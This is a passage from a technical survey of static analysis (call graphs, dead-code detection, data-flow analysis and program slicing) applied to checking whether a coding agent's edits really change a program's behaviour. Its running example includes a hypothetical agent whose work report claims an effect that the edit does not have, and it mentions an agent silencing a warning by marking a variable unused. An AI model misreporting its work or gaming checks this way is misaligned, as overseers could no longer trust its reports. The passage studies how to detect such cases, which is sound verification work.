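Other missing edges came from code that runs a function without the usual call syntax. A Python `with` block runs methods named `__enter__` and `__exit__`, and code that seems to read a stored value may run a function that the programmer has marked as a property. These two forms made up 29 of the 73 missing edges in asciinema. The capitalisation of class names also mattered. Across both programs, Joern's graph lacked an edge for 9 of 11 calls that create an object from a class with a lower-case name, but it had an edge for all 7 calls that create an object from a class with a capitalised name.

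A newer version of Joern, the latest on 20 October 2026, marked the same functions as unreachable. Following references to functions as well as calls made 10 of the 123 functions in asciinema reachable, but none of the 24 in Sublist3r.

A second call graph would not have exposed the problem either. In asciinema, 66 functions were unreachable in both Joern's call graph and the hand-drawn one, but 57 of them ran. This may be partly because the people who drew the graph did not count `with` blocks and property reads as calls.

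### A third verdict

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski's system can also answer "unknown". It first looks for a path to a function, and if it finds one, the verdict is "reachable" and stays that way. If it finds none, it looks for signs that the graph is incomplete around that function, and any one of five signs changes "not reachable" to "unknown":

- The function's name starts with an underscore. Python programmers use such names for private functions and for methods that Python itself calls, such as `__init__`.
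- The target is a class with no reached methods, or its name suggests a role in a framework, such as "plugin".
- The function has no edges at all, in or out.
- Its file has fewer than 0.5 edges per function.
- The whole graph has fewer than 0.05 edges per function.

The rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema to "unknown" and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. Most of these changes depended on function names, since the counts fell to 14 and 0 without the underscore sign. The rule left the functions behind asciinema's subcommands as "not reachable" because they have ordinary names and many edges nearby; the missing edge is several calls further up. It also changed none of the verdicts for the five security warnings that Joern's graph had placed in unreachable code, although all five were in functions that ran.

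It is unclear whether the rule separates wrong verdicts from correct ones, because only 15 of the functions judged unreachable never ran, and the rule changed the verdicts on 5 of those too. If every public function counts as an entry point, only functions whose names start with an underscore can be unreachable. The rule then changes every "not reachable" verdict on a public function, which gives the developer no information.

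When used to check a coding agent, the rule about missing edges can turn a correct alarm into "unknown". As worded, it would do this to the one correct alarm in the web page example, because nothing calls `export_csv` and `export_csv` calls nothing else in the project. An "unknown" is still useful if it leads to another check, such as searching the whole project for the function's name or trying to export a file.

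Rafieian and colleagues took a more direct approach by making call-graph tools report where their analysis had failed. Their system, CGRizz, runs a set of Java programs and finds calls that happen but are missing from a tool's graph. A language model then proposes a cause for a missing call. CGRizz accepts the proposal only if a probe detects the suspected pattern in the running program, a small new program reproduces the missing call, and a warning inserted in the tool's code appears when the tool encounters the pattern. The researchers checked all 151 causes that CGRizz accepted and found them all correct.

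The modified tools then need neither the language model nor a run of the program. On eight new programs, their warnings covered 75–83% of the causes of missing calls. Some warnings also appeared for unrelated code, so a warning means only that the graph may be incomplete. The tools gave no warning for the remaining causes, so a developer who trusted every dead-code alarm that came without a warning would sometimes delete live code.

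### How complete call graphs are in practice

*Systematic Evaluation of the Unsoundness of Call Graph Construction Algorithms for Java* (2018) observes that researchers understand the precision of call graphs well but not their recall. Later studies measured recall by running programs, recording the calls, and counting how many of those calls the static graph contained.

For Java, *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) reports a median recall of 0.884, so in a typical case the graph lacked about 12% of what ran. Special support for dynamic features raised the median to 0.935 but made the analysis much slower. More of the gaps came from objects that code outside Java had created or accessed, and from methods that the Java system itself calls, than from reflective method calls.

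Results can be much better for simple programs. Helm and colleagues tested eight implementations on Jasml, a Java program of about 5,600 lines. Seven found every method that ran from the chosen entry point, and the eighth found 99.5%. Helm and colleagues warn that results for one program may not hold for another, and that two implementations of the same algorithm can differ considerably.

Most of the evidence for Python concerns PyCG, a static call-graph tool introduced in *PyCG* (2021). Helm and colleagues note that it passes 103 of 112 small tests of individual language features (92%) but had only 70% recall on five real applications, measured against hand-drawn graphs. *DyPyBench* (2024) compared PyCG with recorded runs of 39 projects. PyCG's graphs contained 49% of the calls observed in those runs and 48.5% of the functions called.

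That last figure understates how well PyCG finds dead code. Of the called functions that were missing, 59% were methods of Python's built-in types, such as `strip` for text, which a dead-code check can ignore. About 12% of the mismatches occurred because the two tools gave the same function different names. If these groups don't overlap, about 15% of all called functions were missing for other reasons, and a dead-code check could wrongly flag those as dead.

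The figures for Android are much worse. Samhi and colleagues tested 1,000 apps with random taps and other input for five minutes each and recorded the methods that ran. On the 126 apps that every static tool could process, the tools missed an average of 61% of the methods that had run. The recorded runs covered only 8% of an app's methods on average, so the comparison could reveal only some of the methods the tools miss. The 126 apps were also probably among the simplest.

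One of the tools, FlowDroid, can build its graph with several algorithms. The graph contained 66% of an app's own methods with class hierarchy analysis, 52% with rapid type analysis, and 12% with SPARK, the most precise algorithm. If the SPARK graph were right, 88% of the methods that developers wrote for their apps would be dead code, which Samhi and colleagues consider unlikely.

The Java and Android studies differ on how much precise algorithms reduce recall. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* reports that they hardly reduced it. Samhi and colleagues found a sharp reduction but could not tell whether the algorithms or their implementations caused it. One possible reason for the difference is that precise algorithms rely on finding where a program creates its objects. Android creates many of an app's objects itself, so an analyser that doesn't model Android may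 treat those objects' classes as unused.

*Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) distinguishes several ways to measure recall. One averages over the places where calls occur, and earlier work using it reported recall above 80% for most programs. Another counts the functions that a search from the entry points reaches. Dead-code detection depends on this second measure, which can be low even when the first is high, because a single missing call near an entry point can keep the search from reaching hundreds of functions.

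### How accurate dead-code detectors are

Malavolta and colleagues tested dead-code detectors on 39 versions of a to-do list app, written by different developers with different JavaScript frameworks. They established which functions in each app were actually dead and compared three tools. Their own tool, Lacuna, combines the call graphs of several analysers. Its best configuration used TAJS, a static analyser, and a recording of the functions that ran while the page loaded. UFFRemover and Muzeel identify dead functions mainly by observing which functions run. The researchers tested UFFRemover twice, once with only the page load and once with scripts that used every main feature of the app.

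Here precision is the share of reported functions that were really dead, and recall is the share of dead functions that the tool reported. The figures are averages over the 39 apps:

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lacuna (TAJS and page load) | 82.5% | 97.2% |
| UFFRemover, page load only | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| UFFRemover, scripted use | 94.9% | 79.1% |
| Muzeel | 63.2% | 68.5% |

About one in six of the functions Lacuna flagged as dead was actually live, but it missed less than 3% of the dead functions. UFFRemover wrongly flagged fewer functions when scripts used the app's features, since many functions run only after somebody clicks something.

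Using five analysers in Lacuna raised its precision to 88.1%, so it gave fewer false alarms, but lowered its recall to 54.3%. The combined graph contained every edge that any of the five had found, including wrong ones, which made dead functions look alive.

These results may not hold for agents' edits. The 39 apps all do the same simple job, and the tools also searched the frameworks inside them, where unused functions are normal. An alarm on a function that an agent has just added is a stronger sign of a problem than an alarm on old library code.

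To limit the damage from false alarms, Lacuna can replace a function flagged as dead with a short stand-in that, if called, fetches the original code from a server and runs it. A developer could similarly test an alarm by adding a line to the flagged function that logs each call. If the log records even one call from real use, that proves the alarm false.

### What everyday tools trace

Many developers use simpler tools that don't build a full call graph. Microsoft's *Verification-driven tooling prompts for fast-moving codebases* (2026) describes an engineer's dead-code script that combined four of them. Ruff looks for unused imports and variables in Python, Biome for unused imports in JavaScript and TypeScript, and Vulture for Python definitions that nothing refers to. Knip follows the imports and exports between JavaScript or TypeScript files to find unused modules.

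Vulture collects the names that the code defines and the names that the code uses, then reports definitions whose names are never used. It would report `export_csv`, and it would also report `list_findings` unless the developer told it to ignore functions marked with `@app.get`. Since Vulture doesn't search from entry points, it misses two dead functions that call each other. It also misses a dead method named `close` if the program calls `close` on any other object. It would miss `export_csv` if it scanned a test that used the function.

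Knip starts from entry points, but it follows files and exported names, not calls. If an agent adds a new file and nothing imports it, Knip can report the file. But if another file imports a function from the new file and never calls it, Knip counts the export as used. To find that error, you need a linter (a tool that checks code for common mistakes) that reports unused imports.

None of the four tools worked out the types of objects, so even together they didn't detect unused private members, which are functions or variables that only their own class may use. The team never fixed the script.

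The Microsoft post recommends testing the tools before relying on them. For each kind of dead code, a developer adds a small example that the tool should report, such as an unused private method. For each kind of hidden call, the developer adds an example that the tool should not report, such as a plugin that the program loads by name. The post also lists code to exclude from the start, including generated files and features that a setting can switch on in production. These examples take little time to run and reveal false alarms and misses specific to the project.

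### Methods that agents add and people delete

It is hard to measure how much needless code agents write, because most projects keep no list of dead functions. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) used deletions as a rough guide. They studied 1,664 merged pull requests that agents had opened in 197 Python projects. These added 12,343 methods, of which 323 (2.6%) were deleted before the merge.

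Three-quarters of the pull requests had no revisions, so nobody had removed anything from them. In the 397 that had revisions, 9.9% of the added methods were removed. Neither figure measures the rate of dead code, because a developer may delete a working method when the requirements change or the project already has a similar one, and a dead method may survive the merge because the reviewer didn't notice it.

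Deleted methods tended to be longer and to have longer names. Watanabe and colleagues trained a statistical model on such features to predict which methods would be deleted. It identified 82.5% of them, but only 4.9% of the methods it flagged were later deleted, so a reviewer would look at about 20 flagged methods to find one.

They also gave each method's code to GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, and asked whether the method would survive the review. It identified only 2.6% of the deleted methods. In one case, it predicted that a method would survive because it had clear names and followed good practice, but the developers had deleted it. The prompt included nothing from the project except the method's code, so the model could not check whether anything called it.

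## Is the new value ever used? Data-flow analysis

In the web page example, a call-graph search does not flag edit (b), although nothing reads the list that `dedupe(rows)` returns. Data-flow analysis can detect the unused result because it follows values as well as calls. For each point in a program, it works out facts such as which variables a later statement may read, or which assignment gave a variable its current value.

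### Passing facts along the graph

Gary Kildall, in *A Unified Approach to Global Program Optimization* (1973), described a general method for collecting such facts. The first use was constant propagation, which finds variables that always have the same value at some point in the program, so that a compiler can do the arithmetic in advance. Translated into Python, Kildall's example is:

```python
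a = 1
c = 0
for i in range(10):
    b = 2
    d = a + b
    e = b + c
    c = 4
```

An analysis could try to follow every path through the control-flow graph and keep the facts that hold on all of them, but a loop creates endlessly many paths. Kildall's method keeps one set of facts per node instead:

1. The first two lines give the facts a = 1 and c = 0, which the analysis passes to the top of the loop.
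2. It carries them through the loop body and ends with a = 1, b = 2, c = 4, d = 3 and e = 2.
3. An arrow leads from the end of the body back to the top, where the two sets meet. Only a = 1 is in both, so the analysis drops everything else.
4. Because the set at the top has changed, the analysis goes through the body again, this time without a value for `c` or `e`. The set at the top stays the same, so the analysis stops.

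The result is that `d` is always 3, while `e` varies (it is 2 on the first pass and 6 afterwards). The process must end because each set is finite and can only shrink. Kildall also proved that the order in which the analysis visits the nodes does not affect the result.

Other data-flow analyses work the same way but collect different facts, combine them differently where paths meet, or pass them backwards.

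### Live variables

A variable is live at some point if a later statement may read its current value. For each statement $n$, let $use(n)$ be the variables it reads and $def(n)$ the variables it assigns. The sets $in(n)$ and $out(n)$ hold the variables that are live just before and just after it:

$$in(n) = use(n) \cup (out(n) - def(n))$$

$$out(n) = \bigcup_{s \in succ(n)} in(s)$$

Here $succ(n)$ is the set of statements that can run directly after $n$. A variable is live before a statement if the statement reads it, or if it is live afterwards and the statement does not overwrite it. The analysis works backwards through the program because liveness depends on the statements that run later.

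To apply this to the web handler, a tool first gives the unnamed result of `dedupe(rows)` a name, such as `tmp`. It then works up from the last statement:

| Statement | use | def | out | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return to_json(rows)` | rows | none | none | rows |
| `rows = sorted(rows, ...)` | rows | rows | rows | rows |
| `tmp = dedupe(rows)` | rows | tmp | rows | rows |
| `rows = fetch(limit=100)` | none | rows | rows | none |

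A second pass changes nothing, so the sets are final. `tmp` is not in the out set of the statement that assigns it, so no later statement can read the value. The tool can therefore raise an alarm on edit (b). If the agent had written `rows = dedupe(rows)`, the out set would have contained `rows` and the tool would not have raised an alarm.

Møller and Schwartzbach give an example with a loop that ends in `z = z-1`. The loop body reads `z` in several places, but on each pass it assigns `z` a new value before reading it, so the subtraction is useless. A tool that only searched for the name `z` would find those reads and miss the error.

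The equations take the union over all successors, so one path with a read is enough to make a variable live, even if that path never runs. The analysis can therefore miss a dead value, but any value it reports as dead is dead, provided the tool has accounted for every way of reading it.

### Definitions and their uses

A definition, in this context, is an assignment that gives a variable a value. Reaching-definitions analysis works forwards and determines which definitions may have supplied the current values:

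$$out(n) = gen(n) \cup (in(n) - kill(n))$$

$$in(n) = \bigcup_{p \in pred(n)} out(p)$$

The set $gen(n)$ contains the definition made by statement $n$, $kill(n)$ contains all other definitions of the same variable, and $pred(n)$ contains the statements that can run directly before $n$.

A tool can use these sets to build definition-use chains, which link each definition to the statements that may read it. In the handler, `dedupe` and `sorted` both read the list from `fetch`, `to_json` reads the list from `sorted`, and nothing reads the list from `dedupe`.

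The same method catches edit (c) if the tool tracks values between functions. The only caller passes 100, so the new default of 20,000 is never used. This finding could be a false alarm if the call graph is missing a caller.

### Dead stores, unread parameters and ignored results

Compilers have long used these analyses to delete useless computations. In *Effective Bug Detection with Unused Definitions*, Zhong, Xiang and colleagues (2024) used them to find errors in large C and C++ programs, reasoning that a programmer who computes a value usually means to use it. They sampled 60 unused values that developers had removed from four projects between 2019 and 2021, and 42 of the removals were part of a bug fix.

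A dead store is an assignment whose value the program never reads, either because it overwrites the value first or because no later code uses it. A function in the file server NFS-ganesha fetched the first item in a list of file attributes, then entered a loop that began by fetching the next item into the same variable. As a result, the server never copied the first attribute, which could lead to wrong file permissions.

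Another function in NFS-ganesha took the size of a log buffer as a parameter, but its first line set that parameter to 1400, so changing the buffer size in the configuration had no effect. A coding agent that added such a setting could truthfully point to the new option, the code that reads it and the call that passes it on, even though the setting didn't work.

An ignored return value can hide a failure. In MySQL, one function stored the error code from a recovery step and then overwrote it with the code from the next step, so the program kept running after a failed start.

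An edit can also stop an existing value from being used. In NFS-ganesha, one developer wrote code that stored an error code in `ret` and tested it a few lines later. A second developer then added another call between those lines and stored its result in `ret` too, which overwrote the first error code before it was tested. Comparing the unused values before and after an agent's edit would reveal this kind of error, even if the agent's work report doesn't cover the older code.

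### Branches that can never run

Constant propagation can show that a condition always has the same outcome. In an example from Møller and Schwartzbach, a program sets `x` to 27, reads a number into `y`, and computes `z` from both. If `x` is negative, it computes a new `y` from `z`. Otherwise it sets `y` to 12. It then prints `y`. Since `x` is always 27, the first branch never runs. That branch contained the only read of `z`, so `z` is never used, and the program only reads a number and prints 12.

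The same reasoning supplies the value that a tool needs to report a block under `if EXPORT_ENABLED:` as unreachable.

Constant propagation misses conditions that are always false even though their variables have no fixed values. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 62 patterns of code that can never run, most of them behind such conditions. The programming editor IntelliJ IDEA detected 18. One pattern it missed rounds a number `a` down to get `b` and then tests whether `a` is less than `b`. To detect that this test always fails, a tool would need a rule about rounding. Chen and colleagues chose patterns that evade such tools, so the share detected in ordinary code should be higher.

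### When an unused result still matters

The liveness table proves that nothing reads the list returned by `dedupe`, but it doesn't rule out other effects of the call. For example, Python's `rows.sort()` returns nothing useful but sorts the list in place, and `print` is called only for its effect. A tool that flagged every ignored result would flag both by mistake.

To conclude that edit (b) changes nothing, the tool must also show that `dedupe` is pure. *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems* (2025) notes that there is no agreed definition of purity, but suggests that pure code finishes, gives the same result each time and has no effects. Effects include reading or writing files and any change to the program's state that alters the result of other code.

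Eyolfson and Lam's *Detecting Unread Memory using Dynamic Binary Translation* attributes the Ariane 5 rocket crash to an error that occurred while the rocket's software was computing a value that nothing used.

A tool can check whether `dedupe` has side effects by examining its body. The function assigns nothing outside itself and leaves `rows` unchanged. It builds a new dictionary and returns its values as a new list. It calls only Python's own `values` and `list`, which the tool can look up in a table of functions known to have no side effects. If a function calls others in the project, the tool has to check those first.

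Whether the alarm on edit (b) is correct still depends on what `rows` is. If it is an ordinary list of dictionaries that all contain an `id`, the call is pure and the alarm is correct. If it is a one-pass database cursor, the call would empty it, so an alarm saying the edit had no effect would be false.

Some languages can record effects in their types. An experimental Scala extension called capture checking tracks the references that allow code to use files or the network. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) proposes using it to reject impure code in places that require purity. Without that check, the Scala tool described in the paper assumes that every function is pure, so an impure function causes an error without warning.

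For Python, *An Alternative to Cells for Selective Execution of Data Science Pipelines* (2023) proposes an analysis that classifies functions as pure, impure or unknown. Developers would then label the unknown library functions. Until they do, a tool that treats unknown functions as pure will raise false alarms on calls that have effects, while one that treats them as impure will miss calls that do nothing.

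Many simple checks avoid the problem by reporting only unused variables. Such a check would flag `unique = dedupe(rows)` if nothing read `unique`, but it would miss the agent's actual line, which assigns no variable.

### Where the analysis loses track of a value

A value can reach a reader by a route that does not appear in the code as an ordinary variable. If the tool overlooks the route, a useful value looks unused and the tool raises a false alarm. If it assumes that somebody reads everything sent that way, it misses values that nobody reads. The table gives the usual result for each route:

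| Route | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| alias (a second name for one object) | `top = rows[0]`, then `top["severity"] = 9` | false alarm if the tool follows names only |
| mutable object | a helper removes duplicates from the list it receives and returns nothing | false alarm if the tool ignores changes to arguments |
| global state | a new shared setting that no function reads | miss |
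| database | a new column that no query selects | miss |
| file | a cache file that no program opens | miss |
| network call | an extra field that the receiving service ignores | miss |
| name built at run time | `getattr(config, "max_" + kind)` reads `max_rows` | false alarm on `max_rows` |

In the alias example, no later statement mentions `top`, but `top` and `rows[0]` are the same dictionary, so the page shows the new severity. To recognize this, a tool needs the points-to analysis that some call-graph tools use. Zhong and colleagues' tool, ValueCheck, gives no warning if another variable may refer to the same place in memory. This prevents the false alarm, but the tool misses an unused value if nothing reads it through the other variable either.

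Eyolfson and Lam explain that most compilers report unused values only for local variables and private fields, because other data can have aliases. Everyday tools therefore tend to miss useless writes to shared data. When a value is written to a database or file, or sent over the network, the code that reads it may be in a different program, and no analysis of one repository can establish that this code exists.

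Running the program solves the alias problem, because a monitor can compare the actual memory addresses. Eyolfson and Lam built one, Tracerory, which reports values that a C or C++ program writes to memory and never reads. They tested it on the word processor AbiWord as it converted a document to plain text. AbiWord created 116,436 strings that it never read. It also wrote 11,336 values to a field that only its drawing code reads, and the conversion didn't draw anything. Those values were useless in that run but could be necessary in another. Programs ran about 87 times more slowly under the monitor, so it is suitable only for occasional use.

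### How often unused-value warnings are right

Zhong and colleagues ran ValueCheck and several existing tools on Linux, MySQL, NFS-ganesha and the encryption library OpenSSL, then compared the warnings with the bugs that developers confirmed:

| Tool | Warnings | Confirmed bugs | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer (all but Linux) | 66 | 14 | 79% |
| Smatch (Linux only) | 147 | 28 | 81% |
| Coverity | 170 | 64 | 62% |
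| ValueCheck | 210 | 154 | 27% |

The paper calls the last column false positives, but an unconfirmed warning can still be right that a value is unused. Of ValueCheck's 56 unconfirmed warnings, developers acknowledged 51 as minor defects, and the other 5 concerned debugging or outdated code. So the share of warnings about values that are in fact used was probably far below 27%. That share is the relevant one for checking an agent, because if the agent says its new value changes the program and nothing reads the value, the claim is doubtful even if the leftover code is harmless.

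The comparison favours ValueCheck somewhat, because some of the projects had already fixed the problems that other tools report. The Clang compiler gave no warnings, partly because maintainers regularly fix them. Clang also reports a variable only if nothing reads it, so if the function reads the variable even once, Clang misses every dead store to it.

ValueCheck's accuracy depends heavily on filtering. It started with 9,542 unused values and discarded all but 210. For example, it drops values that developers have marked as unused and results that most callers of the same function ignore. In a sample of 400 discarded cases, 7 were real bugs. If an agent marked its own variable as unused to silence a warning, ValueCheck would discard that case too.

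ValueCheck also considers only values that cross from one developer's code to another's. When Zhong and colleagues removed that rule, the number of real bugs among the 20 highest-ranked warnings for each project fell from 74 to 28 in total. A similar rule would keep edit (b), since the agent calls a function that was already in the file. It would exclude a useless call if the agent had written both the call and the function.

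Comparable figures for Python are harder to find. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules, speed and settings of five popular linters, but not how many of their warnings were correct. The fastest, Ruff, took about a second at most on each of 1,000 projects, even with every rule switched on. A developer can therefore run it before and after each edit with almost no delay.

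### Following values through whole Python programs

The most recent accuracy figures for Python data-flow tools concern security. *PyFlow* (Yao, Gu and Yan, 2026) compared nine tools that look for vulnerabilities, such as a web address that lets a visitor run commands on the server. Several of them use taint analysis, a data-flow analysis that marks values from untrusted sources and reports any that reach a dangerous operation.

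The researchers used 240 synthetic programs, half of them vulnerable and half repaired, and 108 known vulnerabilities from 62 real projects. The table gives the precision (correct reports) and recall (vulnerabilities found) of PyFlow and four of the other tools:

| Tool | Precision, synthetic | Recall, synthetic | Precision, real | Recall, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyFlow | 83.7% | 85.8% | 71.2% | 48.1% |
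| Semgrep | 83.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| CodeQL | 84.5% | 40.8% | 72.3% | 31.8% |
| Snyk | 91.2% | 70.5% | 80.0% | 11.9% |
| Pysa | 60.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Yao and colleagues developed PyFlow themselves and ran the other tools with default settings. By their own figures, four of the other eight tools had better precision than PyFlow on the synthetic programs, although they also credit PyFlow with the best precision there.

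None of these figures measures how well a tool detects ineffective changes. A security tool that overlooks a route between two points misses a vulnerability, whereas a check for unused values that overlooked the same route would raise a false alarm. PyFlow's misses on the synthetic programs came from incomplete descriptions of library code and from attributes whose names the program builds at run time with `setattr`. A check for unused values would face both problems as soon as a value left the function that created it. Finding that nothing reads the result of `dedupe` is much easier, because it only requires searching `list_findings`.

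PyFlow was also limited by time. It had ten minutes to analyze each of 206 versions of the real programs, and it ran out of time on 45. The researchers counted those runs as finding nothing, so some of the missing recall is due to PyFlow's slowness rather than errors in its analysis.

One remedy is to analyse only the code around the point in question, but much more precisely. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tried this on 200 security warnings about Android device drivers, 160 of which were false alarms. A language model wrote a small program that set up the relevant code, and the C analyser Frama-C determined whether the reported error could occur there. Depending on the model, this eliminated 78 to 102 of the false alarms and kept all 40 real bugs. An agent's edit is often small enough to analyse this way, but the small program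 has to use the code in the same ways as the real one. If it left out the only caller that reads a new value, the analyser would wrongly report the value as unused.

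## Does the change influence the output? Program slicing

In the web handler, nothing reads the list that `dedupe(rows)` returns, so a check for unused values can report it. A small change to the agent's edit would defeat that check:

```python
unique = dedupe(rows)
log.debug(len(unique))
```

A later statement now reads the list, but only to log its length, and the page still shows duplicates. To find this fault, a tool has to start from the page and work back to everything that can affect it.

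*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) showed how to automate this. The developer picks a statement and the variables that matter there, which together form the slicing criterion. The tool deletes statements that cannot affect those variables. The remaining program, called a slice, gives the variables the same values as the original. It is now usually called a backward slice, because the tool works backwards from a result. A forward slice contains every statement that a chosen value can affect.

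To check whether an agent's edit can affect an output, a developer can see whether the backward slice from the output contains the edit, or whether the forward slice from the edit contains the output.

### Data and control dependence

A statement has a data dependence on another if it may read a value the other assigned. Data dependences are the links in a definition-use chain. A statement has a control dependence on a condition if the condition's outcome decides whether the statement runs. A program dependence graph has a node for each statement and condition, and an arrow for each dependence.

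Horwitz and Reps (1992), in *The Use of Program Dependence Graphs in Software Engineering*, use a program that measures a circle. In Python it would be:

```python
pi = 3.14
rad = 3
if debug:
    rad = 4
area = pi * (rad * rad)
circ = 2 * pi * rad
print(area)
print(circ)
```

The backward slice from `print(circ)` follows the arrows in reverse. `circ` is computed from `pi` and `rad`. The value of `rad` may come from either of its assignments, and whether `rad = 4` runs depends on `debug`. The slice therefore contains everything except the two lines that calculate and print the area. The forward slice from `pi = 3.14` contains both calculations and both `print` calls, but not the lines that set `rad`.

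The slicer visits each node at most once, so the time it needs grows in proportion to the size of the slice.

### Slicing the findings page

For the web handler, the criterion is the value that `list_findings` returns. The comments show which parts belong to the backward slice:

```python
def fetch(limit=20000):                       # limit yes, 20000 no
    return db.query("SELECT id, severity FROM findings LIMIT ?", limit)  # yes

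def dedupe(rows):
    return list({row["id"]: row for row in rows}.values())  # no

def export_csv(rows):
    return "\n".join(f"{row['id']},{row['severity']}" for row in rows)  # no

@app.get("/findings")
def list_findings():
    rows = fetch(limit=100)                   # yes
    dedupe(rows)                              # no
    rows = sorted(rows, key=lambda row: row["severity"])  # yes
    return to_json(rows)                      # yes
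```

The returned value depends on the sorted rows, which depend on the sort key and on the rows from `fetch`. The rows from `fetch` depend on the database query, which depends on `limit`, and `limit` gets its value from the argument 100.

The graph should have an arrow from the default, 20000, to `limit` only for calls that omit the argument. No call omits it, so edit (c) is outside the slice and the tool correctly raises an alarm. A tool that works with whole lines would miss the fault, because the changed line also declares `limit`, and that declaration is in the slice.

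Edits (a) and (b) are outside the slice too. Edit (d) is inside, so the tool correctly raises no alarm about its influence, but the slice doesn't show that the least severe findings come first.

To find the fault in edit (b), the slicer needs the information that `dedupe` leaves `rows` unchanged. If it treated every call as a possible change to any list passed in, the sorted rows would seem to depend on `dedupe`, and the tool would miss the fault. Horwitz, Reps and Binkley (1990), in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, found a similar unnecessary call in one of their own slices. They solve this by first working out which variables each function can modify, either directly or through the functions it calls.

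Library functions such as `db.query` raise the same problem when their code isn't available. Horwitz and colleagues say the slicer must then assume that every input can affect every output, unless someone supplies a more precise description. That assumption avoids false alarms but makes the slice larger.

### Matching calls with returns

Suppose the program also has a summary page that counts the findings:

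```python
@app.get("/summary")
def summary():
    return to_json({"findings": len(fetch())})
```

This call omits the argument, so the default applies. Edit (c) influences the output here because raising the default from 100 to 20,000 lets the count go above 100. The findings page still passes 100, so the agent's claim about that page is still false. The tool should report that the edit affects `/summary` but not `/findings`.

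To handle several functions, Horwitz and colleagues join the functions' dependence graphs into a system dependence graph. Arrows lead from each argument to the matching parameter, and from a function's result back to the call. A slicer that followed all these arrows backwards would give the wrong answer for `/findings`. It would go from the page into `fetch`, reach `limit`, and then continue to every caller, including `summary`, where it would find 20000. No run can take that path, because `summary` would have to call `fetch` and `fetch` would have to return its result to `list_findings`.

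The solution is to add a summary edge at each call, from an argument to the result, wherever the function can use that argument to compute the result. The slicer then makes two passes:

1. Starting from the criterion, it moves within functions and out to their callers. When it meets a call, it follows the summary edges past it without entering the called function.
2. Starting from everything it has found, it enters the called functions but never goes from a function to its callers.

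For the findings page, the first pass steps over the call to `fetch` and finds the argument 100. The second pass enters `fetch` and finds the query and `limit` but cannot continue to `summary`, so the slice correctly leaves out 20000. If the criterion were inside `fetch`, the first pass would go out to both callers, which would be correct because either can supply the limit.

Weiser's method for programs with several functions does not match calls with returns. Horwitz and colleagues show the effect on a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 and uses one `Add` procedure for both the running total and the counter. When applied to the counter, Weiser's method returns the whole program, while their two-pass method leaves out the running total.

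Building the system dependence graph takes the most computation. After that, each slice takes time at most proportional to the graph's size, so a tool can build the graph once and take a slice for every page.

### Comparing slices before and after an edit

A slice of the new version shows whether an output depends on the changed code. Comparing that slice with the old version's also covers deletions, which leave no code in the new version to look for. Horwitz's *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program* (1990) attributes this comparison to *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs* (1989), which used it to merge programs safely.

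The tool takes the backward slice from the same output in both versions. If the slices match, both versions produce the same values at that output from any starting state on which both finish. Horwitz and Reps call this the Slicing Corollary. If the slices differ, the edit may have changed the output.

With the summary page in place, the four edits give this result:

| Output | Difference between the old and new slices |
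|---|---|
| `/findings` | the sort key |
| `/summary` | the default limit |

The sort key comes from edit (d) and the default limit from edit (c). Edits (a) and (b) don't change any output's slice, so the tool raises an alarm on both. It also raises an alarm on the claim that edit (c) changes the findings page.

A text diff shows which lines changed, but not whether the change influences the output. When Horwitz and Reps change `3.14` to `3.1416` in the circle program, a diff marks only the line with the assignment. Comparing slices marks five lines: the assignment, both calculations and both outputs.

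But slices can differ even when the values are the same. Horwitz gives an example in which a programmer stores 3.14 in a variable named `PI` and uses the variable in place of the number. Every result stays the same, but the slices for the area and volume now contain an extra assignment. If a coding agent made this edit, a tool that treated every difference between slices as a change in behaviour would wrongly reject a report of "no change in behaviour" and wrongly accept a claim that the edit corrected the area.

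Horwitz describes a more precise method that groups statements by the values they produce, and it detects that the two versions calculate the same area. As published in 1990, the method handled only programs without functions, arrays or pointers, so it could not have analysed the web example.

Both methods depend on matching the corresponding parts of the two versions. An editor can track each statement as the programmer moves it, or a tool can search for the best match afterwards. Finding the match that minimizes the overall difference can take impractically long in the worst case. When checking an agent, the tool can often consider only outputs with stable names, such as the web addresses here.

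Slices can also help a developer decide what to test. Horwitz and Reps describe how to extract a smaller program, called Changes, that reproduces all the changed behaviour, so that only this program needs retesting. Gallagher, Hall and Black use slicing to identify parts of a system that a change could not have affected, and select tests accordingly. If an agent's report cites only tests of unaffected parts, the fact that they passed is not evidence that the change works.

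### Following one path to one output

A large slice is hard to read, but a developer checking one claim may need only the route from the edit to one output. For code inside a single function, this consists of the statements in both the forward slice from the edit and the backward slice from the output. The route from the raised default to the summary page is short:

`20000` → `limit` → `db.query(...)` → `fetch()` → `len(...)` → `to_json(...)` → response of `/summary`

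There is no such route to `/findings`. The route that does exist also shows how the edit takes effect. The limit caps the number of rows, and the page counts those rows. A developer can compare this with the explanation in the work report.

*Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) presents codebadger, a tool that can do this kind of search. It uses Joern's graphs and lets language models request slices and paths without writing Joern queries. One of its algorithms starts from chosen sources, follows dependences forward, and collects paths that reach chosen destinations. Lekssays uses it for security, with untrusted input as the source, but the source could be an agent's edit.

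The algorithm stops after collecting a set number of paths. If a developer submits several edits together, paths from the first edit could use up the quota and make the others look ineffective. Checking one edit at a time prevents this.

The underlying graph may also be incomplete, as Joern's call graph for asciinema was. A slicer built on such a graph would miss dependences that pass through the missing calls, so it would raise false alarms.

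### How large slices are

Binkley, Gold and Harman (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Static Program Slice Size*, computed every slice of 43 programs, the largest of which had 136,000 lines. With their most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program.

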